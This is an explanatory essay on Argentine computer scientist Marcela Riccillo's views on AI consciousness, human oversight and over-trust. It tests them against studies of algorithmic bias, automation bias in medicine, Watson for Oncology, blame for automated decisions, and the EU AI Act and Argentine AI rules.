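# Marcela Riccillo on AI ethics, bias, accountability and regulation

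## Who Marcela Riccillo is and how she describes AI

Marcela Riccillo is an Argentine computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics and explains both to general audiences. She holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and specialises in humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. She describes AI as a useful tool without a mind of its own, and she believes people should make the decisions, though machines may offer suggestions. Her views on AI ethics are based on this understanding of AI.

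### Career and main texts

An early interview with Riccillo appears in *Robótica*, an undated magazine from Conectar Igualdad, an Argentine government programme that gave netbooks to school pupils. The interview can be dated to 2012 or 2013 because the masthead lists Juan Manuel Abal Medina as cabinet chief, a post he held from December 2011 to November 2013, and Riccillo mentions a robot football title that a Virginia Tech team had won the year before. The interviewer introduced her as a researcher in humanoid robotics, and she recalled, laughing, that a Bionic Woman pencil case was one of the first signs of her interest in machines.

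By June 2016 she was teaching data science at UBA and doing AI research at the Hospital Italiano, a large private hospital in Buenos Aires. At the end of that year she was working at IBM with Watson, an AI system the company offered for uses including support for medical diagnosis. This is her most recent job with a firm date, and her current position is unconfirmed.

Two texts from 2016 contain most of what Riccillo says about AI. *¿Robots con Conciencia Artificial?* ("Robots with Artificial Consciousness?") is a signed two-page article in the June 2016 third issue of *Bit & Byte* (2016), the magazine of the computer science faculty at the National University of La Plata. The dean's editorial presented the article as a challenge to readers. The second text is a report in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación of a talk she gave at the first CACIDI, an Argentine congress on computer science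 research. The report is undated, but IEEE (2016), the engineering association behind the published proceedings, places CACIDI 2016 in Buenos Aires from 30 November to 2 December, so she gave the talk about half a year after the article came out.

The wording in the article is Riccillo's own. The newspaper's reporter quoted her directly on machine learning and on the danger of trusting machines, but paraphrased her remarks on conscious machines, so the wording there may be the reporter's.

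### From reacting to learning

In the Conectar Igualdad interview, Riccillo said that intelligence has many definitions and chose to define it as reacting to the environment. A crane that lifts things under an operator's control has no intelligence, but a robot has some if it can avoid bumping into the table, learn where things are, or answer a person who talks to it. By that standard, the Da Vinci surgical robot, which she went on to describe with some admiration, has no intelligence either, since the surgeon steers its arms from a console as if with a joystick.

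In 2016, Riccillo kept the definition and explained how the robot works. Its sensors, which she compares to biological senses, detect a wall ahead, and a human-written program then makes the robot turn. She says robot vacuum cleaners, artificial pets and self-driving cars work the same way.

A robot of this sort doesn't need to learn anything, because its programmer foresaw the wall and wrote down what to do about it. In machine learning, developers give a system examples from which it extracts patterns, instead of writing every rule by hand. At CACIDI, La Nación reported, Riccillo used desks as an example. She gives the machine examples of desks instead of programming it with what a desk is, and when she later shows it another one, it is ready to recognise it.

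The older method is difficult because a desk is hard to define. A desk has a flat top and legs and stands at about the height of a seated person's elbows, but so does a kitchen table, and a standing desk is taller. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects pictures labelled "desk" or "not a desk" and writes a program containing a great many adjustable numbers. For a picture *x* and a set of numbers *w*, the program computes a guess, *f(x, w)*. A training procedure compares the guess with the label, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times over all the pictures, until the average error is low. People choose the form of *f*, the way of measuring error and the pictures, but the training procedure sets the final values of *w*. Those values contain whatever the system has in place of a definition of a desk.

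Riccillo told the congress that such systems were still far from perfect. Her example was Google image software that treated a person's arm as part of every dumbbell. The software presumably learned this from its training photographs, not from a rule written by someone at Google. Most of those photographs probably showed somebody lifting the weight, and nothing in the training marked the arm as irrelevant.

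### Consciousness, intention and common sense

Riccillo opens her article by saying that robots today have no consciousness, emotions or feelings, though they can appear to. Her examples are robot waiters in China, robot receptionists in Japan with very realistic artificial skin that resembled women in their twenties, and a robot actor that greeted museum visitors in England. She writes that they are still machines, without desires or intentions, even if they have striking eyes or walk on legs. In her view, they seem human because people project their own feelings on to them.

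Some years earlier, in the Conectar Igualdad interview, she had made the same distinction between expressing a feeling and having one. She said a robot could express feelings but could not decline to do something because it was not in the mood. She also thought robots' appearance was well ahead of their intelligence. Some androids could converse, but poorly, at a level the Osaka roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had compared to a five-year-old's.

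The interview also has some anecdotal support for the idea of projection. Researchers had told Riccillo that adults were rather afraid of a robot that received guests at a Spanish hotel, while children went up and touched it. She also said that people in the West tend to see robots as tools that might take their jobs, while people in the East tend to see them as companions, like the comic-book hero Astro Boy. If the same kind of machine can frighten some people and charm others, much of the reaction must come from the people. This explains how someone could credit a robot with feelings it lacks, but it does not show that the robot lacks them. For that, Riccillo relies on a separate claim that the behaviour of humanoids follows their programming absolutely.

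She is much less certain about the future. Some laboratories were studying whether they could give robots an artificial consciousness, but Riccillo writes that none exists today and that nobody knows whether one ever will, because science has not settled how biological consciousness works. This is a little hard to reconcile with the denial at the start of the article. Without an agreed account of consciousness in people and animals, there is no agreed test to apply to a machine, so a confident "no" needs some other basis. That "no" is easy to accept for a vacuum cleaner or a mechanical receptionist, but it becomes harder to defend as the machines grow more complicated.

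Her tone had also changed since the interview. In 2012 or 2013 she was "totally against" conscious robots because they would suffer, for instance when their owners replaced them with newer models. She still thought they were possible, and said that researchers who set themselves a goal will most likely reach it. By 2016 she had dropped the prediction, and her moral concern was for the people around the robot rather than the robot itself. Humans learn ethical principles as they grow up and gain experience, and she asked whether researchers would be able to give a conscious robot what it needs to live among them.

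Common sense is the one ability Riccillo expects robots to have great trouble acquiring. She does not define it, but she says that it belongs to people today and that people bring feelings, experience and emotions to each decision. She seems to mean both knowing everyday facts, such as where a dumbbell ends and an arm begins, and knowing what matters in a particular case.

### Complete AI

At CACIDI, Riccillo distinguished ordinary AI from what she calls complete artificial intelligence. Ordinary AI covers everything that existed in 2016, from the desk recogniser to Watson. La Nación paraphrased her as saying that complete AI could become so complex that it gave rise to a kind of artificial consciousness, and could then think in terms of its own interests. She considered this distant, but reason enough to bring ethics into AI development.

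In the article, Riccillo uses the terms more loosely, treating artificial consciousness, complete AI and "super" AI as three names for one thing, whereas in the talk she described consciousness as something that might emerge from sufficient complexity. Both versions combine at least three properties: very great ability, some form of awareness, and interests of one's own. Other writers on AI usually separate these properties, with good reason. A system could outperform people at most intellectual work, or pursue an aim its makers never wanted, without experiencing anything. The absence of consciousness therefore doesn't guarantee that the trouble she associates with complete AI is far away.

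### What "programmed" means for a system that learns

The desk example is hard to reconcile with the claim about programming. Riccillo acknowledges in the article that robots learn, putting the word in quotation marks. She mentions self-driving cars that tell a traffic light from a pedestrian, thermostats that learn their owner's preferences, and systems that suggest treatments to doctors after analysing large amounts of information. Then she writes that all of this depends on programming that humans designed and carried out.

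She is right in the broad sense that people write the training procedure, gather the examples and decide to use the result, and a fault can usually be traced to something somebody did or failed to do. But her claim fails for systems that learn if it means that a programmer can point to the line of code behind each action, such as the one that makes her robot turn at the wall. No such line makes the desk recogniser label an object a desk, and its makers may be unable to explain why it accepted one table and rejected another.

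Engineers can check a written rule by reading it, at least in principle, but they mostly have to test a learned rule by trying the system on new cases, and they may never try the case that goes wrong. So the fact that people built a system, which Riccillo uses to argue that nothing in it wants or intends anything, is poor evidence of how it will behave.

### The claims in 2026

Ten years later, the argument is about language models, which produce text and computer code and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The limit on conversation that she described in the interview no longer exists. She also remarked that a robot cannot refuse a task because it doesn't feel like doing it. That difference no longer distinguishes people from machines by outward behaviour, since language models regularly decline requests, though they do so because of their training and not because of a mood.

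Her claim that AI has no intentions has become harder to apply. If "intention" means a felt wish, this claim depends on her other claim, that AI isn't conscious. But in a less demanding sense, acting intentionally means choosing steps that serve an aim. A language model does something very like that when it splits a long task into parts, tries one approach and drops it for another, whether or not it feels anything.

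Projection does not fully explain it, because the finished work exists whatever anyone feels about the model. The example of the robot at the wall helps little here, because nobody wrote code telling the model which step to take next. Riccillo's division between AI and complete AI has no obvious place for a system that can work towards an aim but has not been shown to be conscious.

Her claim about common sense is harder to check because she doesn't define the term, so it is unclear what would count as a machine having it. She says that people bring feelings and experience to each decision, which suggests that a machine falls short because it lacks them.

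The dumbbell error from Riccillo's own talk points to a different cause. The software did not need emotions to tell an arm from a weight, and training it on enough pictures of dumbbells lying on the floor would probably have prevented the error. Better examples may fix some of a machine's lapses of sense but not others, such as misjudging what matters most to a particular patient. Riccillo gives no way to tell in advance which ones they would fix.

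## Bias, error and who should have the last word

After Riccillo's CACIDI talk on how AI and robotics help in medicine, someone in the audience asked her what risks the development of AI carries. La Nación quotes her as saying that "the real and nearest risk" people face is thinking something must be true because an AI system affirms it.

Riccillo's first remedy was that a human being should always have the last word, because a person programmed the machine. Her second was a recommendation she passed on from others, that every university degree covering these subjects should include a course on AI ethics, since people will have to learn not to trust AI systems blindly. She did not say who had made the recommendation.

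Riccillo had reached the same rule about decisions in her article six months earlier, but her reason there was that people have experience and common sense that machines lack, and she didn't mention over-trust. The talk's argument about over-trust is easier to test, because researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

Riccillo does not discuss discrimination or legal liability in either text. But the dumbbell example from her talk helps explain how a machine can come to discriminate, and her rule raises the question of who is to blame when the final decision is wrong.

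### The arm on the dumbbell

The example comes from *Inceptionism*, a post that Google employees Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published in June 2015. They wanted to see what an image-recognition network had learned. Training adjusts the network's numbers, *w*, but they kept these fixed. They started with a picture *x* of random noise and adjusted it little by little to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". They also required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in photographs, because the method worked badly otherwise.

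The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network's training photographs had perhaps never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, training would not have favored a rule that looks for a bar with weights over one that also looks for an arm, because training only counts errors and both rules would make the same number on those photographs.

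Testing the network on more photographs of people lifting would not expose the problem, and a user who saw it label a weightlifter's dumbbell correctly would have no reason to overrule it.

### The same mistake with people

To see how this can harm a group, suppose a developer trains a program to detect a skin infection from 1,000 photographs, half of infected people and half of healthy people. Of the 500 infected people, 475 have light skin, on which the infection looks red. The other 25 have dark skin, on which it shows only as a swelling. Among the healthy people, 40 with light skin have swellings from insect bites. The program could learn either of two simple rules.

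| Invented rule: "infected" if the skin is... | Infections missed, light skin | Infections missed, dark skin | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 of 475 | 25 of 25 | 0 | 25 |
| red or swollen | 0 of 475 | 0 of 25 | 40 | 40 |

Training to minimise the total number of errors produces a program that relies on redness. The program is right 97.5% of the time but misses every infection in people with dark skin, although nobody wrote a rule about skin colour. Redness is like the arm in the earlier example, because it appears with the infection in most of the photographs but isn't the infection itself. A more flexible program could learn a separate rule for dark skin, but only from 25 infected examples.

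The developer could change the outcome by collecting more photographs of infected people with dark skin. With 100 of them instead of 25, the redness rule would make 100 errors and no longer be chosen. Counting a missed infection as twice as bad as a false alarm would also change the outcome, because the redness rule's weighted error would be 50, against 40 for the other rule.

Real systems have also worked better for some groups than for others. Enzo Ferrante, an Argentine researcher who applies machine learning to medical images, gives an example in *¿Por qué deberían importarnos?* (2021). He writes that Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, found that commercial face-recognition systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft worked better on her white friends' faces than on her own.

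More examples don't always help, because the developer may have chosen the wrong thing to predict. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that selected US patients for extra care. The program used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

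The auditors had records for 49,618 patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the pattern, and would probably have found the score reasonable. Giving that doctor the last word does little to reduce algorithmic bias unless somebody else compares results across groups.

### Why the programmer's role does not settle who decides

Riccillo says people should have the last word because people program machines. That is a good reason to hold the makers responsible for what they build, but it doesn't show that the user should decide. People also programmed the pocket calculator, and a shopkeeper who overruled it would usually be wrong. Her argument must also assume that the user is likely to catch errors the makers missed, which her own warning about over-trust makes harder to believe.

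In other cases, no user has time to decide. According to La Nación, the congress discussed the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about one such case, though the newspaper doesn't say who raised it. The survey asked people to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident, such as killing the passengers or killing pedestrians. The MIT team published its main results in *Nature* in 2018, drawing on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

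A passenger can't give a considered answer in the second before a crash. The car's makers have already settled any choice it makes then, knowingly or not. Riccillo's "always" can only cover this case if the last word includes decisions people make at the design stage, and then the person using the machine no longer has the last word.

### What people do with the last word

Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency Riccillo described, in which people accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sánchez recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when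 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These radiologists made the final decision on every image. Still, the experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a clinic, because no patient depended on the answers and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ordinary equipment in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

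A machine can also mislead people without making a false statement, by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance, a danger that Riccillo's description leaves out.

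She may also have been wrong to treat the problem as specific to AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that part of the problem is how people take advice from any source that seems competent, though it doesn't make AI advice safer.

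### Can teaching help?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that bears on both of Riccillo's remedies. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

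Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

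The averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the sound cases, the whole 14.4-point gap in leading diagnoses came from the three cases with planted errors. The second group's doctors would then have been right in about 62% of those three cases (90.5 − 2 × 14.4). So doctors with the last word corrected many of the errors but missed many others.

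The result is discouraging for Riccillo's teaching proposal, though it doesn't refute it. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Nor can it show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none, since both groups had AI advice. A 20-hour course for practising doctors also differs from an ethics course in a degree.

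Such a course could teach the habit of writing down a diagnosis before consulting AI. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Sánchez recommends writing the diagnosis first, along with regular practice without AI, but notes that nobody has measured whether it improves diagnosis. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise, which is closer to what the problem requires than a lecture alone.

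Regular practice matters because a person who has lost the skill to do a task can't supervise a machine that does it. At four Polish centres, the rate at which 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, since the comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, and other things may have changed.

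Evidence from everyday care is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations that compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which the researchers took as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. This counts against the idea that doctors copy whatever a machine gives them, though it doesn't show that a doctor would catch a serious mistake.

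### When people and AI do well together

The best evidence for the arrangement Riccillo wants comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

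The main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so AI-supported screening met their standard for being no worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

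Other results were clearly better. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI. Nobody yet knows whether using AI reduces deaths.

MASAI shows that radiologists can work with AI on a large scale without the collapse in accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues produced. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, but this explanation remains untested. MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much giving humans the final decision contributed. The software also decided by itself how many people would look at each image.

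In some other studies, giving doctors the last word seems to have made results worse than the model's alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, completed by 58 doctors trained to use language models. Those with a language model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. In a US trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it (76% against 74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

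These doctors must have rejected or failed to use much correct advice. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found people overriding algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most. Riccillo warned about people who believe machines too readily, but people who believe them too little are also a problem for a rule that always gives humans the last word.

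This is still a weak case for removing the doctor. The medical reference service epocrates notes that nearly all the evidence that AI does better alone comes from written cases and simulations. In those, somebody has already collected the relevant facts, whereas with a real patient someone has to find them. But the models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026, and a better model would give the doctor fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a right answer.

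### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments, is a useful case because Riccillo was working at IBM with Watson when she gave the talk. Neither of her texts connects her with the oncology product. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Healthcare Dive, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented the slides in June and July 2017.

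The reported cause was poor training. According to Fortune's (2018) account of STAT's findings, IBM staff and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained the system on hypothetical patients instead of real records. IBM disputed the report, calling it neither accurate nor timely. According to the same account, no patients were harmed.

That last fact somewhat supports Riccillo, since Watson only advised and doctors chose the treatment. The doctors may well have rejected the bad suggestions, but the published accounts don't establish that this is why nobody was hurt.

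Researchers in several countries compared Watson's advice with the decisions of hospital cancer teams. They generally counted a case as agreement if Watson had listed the team's choice as "recommended" or "for consideration". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) used the same standard in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. Agreement varied widely even for one type of cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement among 250 patients in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% among 175 patients.

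These figures measure agreement, not whether patients did better. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review where disagreement was mainly due to cost, and a Thai review where it was often due to regional treatment guidelines. Even an effective treatment is a poor recommendation if the patient can't afford it, and a local doctor is likely to know this when a system trained in New York doesn't account for it. This is perhaps the clearest example of the practical judgement Riccillo expects people to contribute.

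### Who takes the blame

The person with the last word is also the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, thinks this is often unjust. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, even if that person had little control over it.

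Riccillo opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and she was the one who faced possible criminal charges.

Elish's longer example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

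This case is awkward for Riccillo's rule because the operators had the last word and used it to overrule a machine that was right.

Doctors can be in a similar position. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who ignored a true alert after a string of false ones would have made the final decision, but the company that built the program and the hospital that bought it would have made that mistake much more likely. Sánchez adds that a doctor may be liable for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice.

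The best reply to Elish is that the person who makes a decision need not bear all the blame for it. A doctor can make the final choice while the developer answers for a defective program and the hospital for buying it without testing it. In *Robótica y Responsabilidad Civil*, an Argentine study of liability for harm caused by robots, Florencia Gianfelici (2022) argues similarly that the law should keep several grounds of liability open instead of relying on one. Riccillo's remark that people program machines is useful here because it draws attention to the makers' responsibility.

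Elish's examples don't show that operators should have less control. At Three Mile Island, a working water gauge might have saved the operators from their mistake. Whoever has the last word needs a way to check the machine, enough time to do it, and the freedom to disagree without punishment. Riccillo specifies none of these conditions, so a hospital could technically follow her rule by having a doctor sign every recommendation without reading it.

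## Privacy, deepfakes and regulation in Europe and Argentina

Riccillo doesn't discuss privacy, deepfakes, misinformation, the EU AI Act or Latin American rules in her known articles, interviews and press quotations. In La Nación's report on CACIDI, Hugo Scolnik, a mathematician on another panel, gives the warnings about encryption and state surveillance. When Riccillo told Conectar Igualdad about small camera robots that would let parents watch their children from work, she didn't mention privacy.

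She has, however, given advice on building AI systems that resembles parts of the EU AI Act. It appears in *No es ciencia ficción*, an El Cronista article on business ethics and AI first printed in the magazine Apertura. The article is undated but looks back on Covid-19 tracking, so it dates from 2020 or later. Riccillo called AI techniques mathematical tools that help people make decisions. She said a machine learns what people teach it, so developers should use data that represent the problem, ask clients or specialists what the system needs to do, and test it in different situations. Other interviewees made the article's comments on European privacy law and regulation.

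### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires openness about some others, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

In 2026 Riccillo was a lecturer at the Instituto Tecnológico de Buenos Aires (ITBA), a private university. ITBA's *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada* (2026), the outline of a course she teaches, suggests systems that count warehouse stock, find anomalies in X-rays or identify a customer's emotion during a support call, and also mentions analysing CVs. The Act would apply to a company that sold such a system in the EU, but not to a student project in Buenos Aires.

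| Use | Treatment under the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stock in photographs | No specific duties | – |
| Inferring a customer's emotion from their voice | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling that customer about the emotion system | Transparency duty | 2 August 2026 |
| Inferring an employee's emotion at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
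| Ranking job applicants' CVs | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from an X-ray | High risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates for the high-risk rules. These rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. On the new timetable, all the bans and transparency duties were in force by 2 December 2026, most of them well before, but the rules on human oversight won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

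### A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis

Suppose a hospital in Madrid buys software that reads chest X-rays. The software labels one patient's X-ray as pneumonia, but the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. Under Riccillo's rule, the doctor should treat the software's result as advice and make the decision using her own judgement. The rule imposes no obligations on the company that made the software or the hospital that bought it.

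The Act gives most of the duties to those two. Under Article 10, the maker must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, which is close to Riccillo's advice in El Cronista. The maker must also test the software, manage its risks, and supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limits. If the software was not trained to detect clots, the instructions should make that clear, so the doctor knows that a result with no mention of a clot does not rule one out.

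Article 14 covers human oversight. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly, especially where a system makes recommendations for people to act on. For example, the software could require the doctor to record her own diagnosis before it shows its suggestion, though the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

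Under Article 26, the hospital has its own duties. It must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor its operation, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties supply much of what Riccillo's rule lacks. But the Act doesn't specify how much time a doctor should have for each case, so a hospital could give her training and authority but too heavy a workload to use them.

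Riccillo asks for more than the Act does in one respect. Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but not that a person decide every case. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to her rule. It generally protects people from fully automated decisions with serious effects, though there are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

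Having a person sign off on an automated decision doesn't necessarily exempt an organisation from Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when granting or refusing a loan. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors approve automated diagnoses without reading them, but the case was about lending.

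The Act lets people affected by listed uses of AI, such as hiring, ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but it doesn't give patients this right when the AI counts as high risk only because it is a medical device. A harmed patient may be better served by the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because the directive treats software as a product, a patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence, which makes it harder to leave all the blame with the doctor.

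Until August 2028, the hospital and the maker mainly have to follow existing medical-device law, which requires an outside check of most diagnostic software. The Act's duties may change before they start, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying fewer of its requirements directly and relying more on medical-device law.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable, because a government can point to the human in charge. They also shift responsibility away from those who chose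 the system.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If it relies on human oversight, it should show evidence that the oversight works, and the public should be able to review the agency's justification and evidence before it goes ahead. The hospital would have to test whether its doctors notice when the software is wrong, and would not buy the software if its safety depends on corrections the doctors fail to make.

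The Act partly answers this objection. It bans some uses regardless of human oversight, and it requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data, testing and accuracy as well as oversight, so a maker can't excuse bad training data because a doctor will check the results. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a watchlist, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

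But the Act doesn't clearly require the experiment Green wants. A maker might try to satisfy the provision on automation bias with an on-screen warning, which may do little. Even trained doctors missed many of the planted errors in the Pakistani trial. So Green's objection remains strong wherever regulators accept a description of human oversight without evidence that the oversight catches mistakes.

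### Teaching people about AI

Riccillo's proposal for AI ethics courses has a rough counterpart in Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy. As originally adopted, the article required companies and public bodies, from February 2025, to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their experience and the setting in which they use it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed having governments encourage such training instead, so employers should check the amended text.

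Riccillo's proposed university course would mainly reach future developers and researchers. Article 4 of the EU AI Act also covers people who use systems built by others, such as nurses and clerks, but it doesn't require an ethics course, an exam or a certificate. A hospital, for example, would need to explain the weaknesses of its particular software to its doctors, which a general degree course could hardly do.

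Her own short courses don't seem to put the proposal into practice. ITBA's *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) has modules on machine learning, images and language, and an introduction that includes good modelling practice. Neither this course nor the applied one has a module on ethics or law. However, both are professional certificates rather than degrees, and she may cover ethics in class discussions.

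### Labelling deepfakes

Article 50 of the Act deals with deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear real. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

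These duties began on 2 August 2026, though the May agreement gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. It also banned, from 2 December, AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

A publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception fits Riccillo's view that people should answer for what machines produce, but it has the weakness Green describes in human oversight, because an editor may approve a text after barely reading it.

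On the eve of the Buenos Aires city legislative election in May 2025, a fake video circulated on X in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his party's leading candidate and endorse a rival from President Javier Milei's party. The city's electoral tribunal ordered its removal. A duty to label deepfakes would do little against someone who anonymously makes one to deceive voters. The hidden marks could help a platform detect such a video, but only if the generator adds them and nobody removes them.

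### Argentine rules

Argentina had no general AI law in early 2026, although members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills. In June 2023, under the government before Milei's, the national undersecretariat for information technology issued recommendations for trustworthy AI in public bodies. They advise diverse project teams, human oversight and attention to data quality.

The recommendations also distinguish carrying out a task from being responsible for it. An algorithm has no free will or agency, so people remain responsible for decisions made with one. This closely resembles Riccillo's argument that machines have no intentions and a person should decide, but nothing indicates that she influenced the text. The recommendations aren't binding, and organisations are poor judges of their own conduct. El Cronista cites a study by the consultancy BCG in which 55% of companies overestimated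 how mature their responsible-AI practices were.

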